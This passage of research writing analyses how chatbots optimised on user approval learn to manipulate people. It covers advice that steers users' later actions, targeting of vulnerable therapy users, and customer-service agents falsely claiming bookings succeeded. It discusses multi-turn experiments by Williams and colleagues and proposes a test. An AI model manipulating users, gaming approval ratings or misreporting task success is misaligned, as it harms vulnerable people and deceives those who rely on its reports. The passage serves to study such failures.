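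Even so, a longer horizon can let new tactics earn reward. In the action-advice setting, the chatbot's advice got credit for ratings the user gave after acting on it. If the reward had covered only the user's immediate reaction, the chatbot would have had less incentive to change what the user did. A second turn also helped the therapy chatbot recognise vulnerable users when their opening messages revealed little. This matches the earlier analysis, in which credit for later turns creates an incentive to prepare a customer for persuasion.

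Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to 10 turns, but harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with conversations of one or two turns. They attribute this to unstable training and expect, but have not shown, that better algorithms will make long-term manipulation more effective. A direct test would keep the same simulated users and ratings, and vary only whether each reply gets credit for its own rating or for all the ratings in the conversation.

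The objection implies that the remedy is a better reward, which is easier to provide in some tasks than in others. Where there is a booking database, as in the customer-service experiments, checking it would remove the reward for falsely claiming success. But no database records whether someone was better off for taking a chatbot's advice, so approval may be the only signal a company can collect cheaply.
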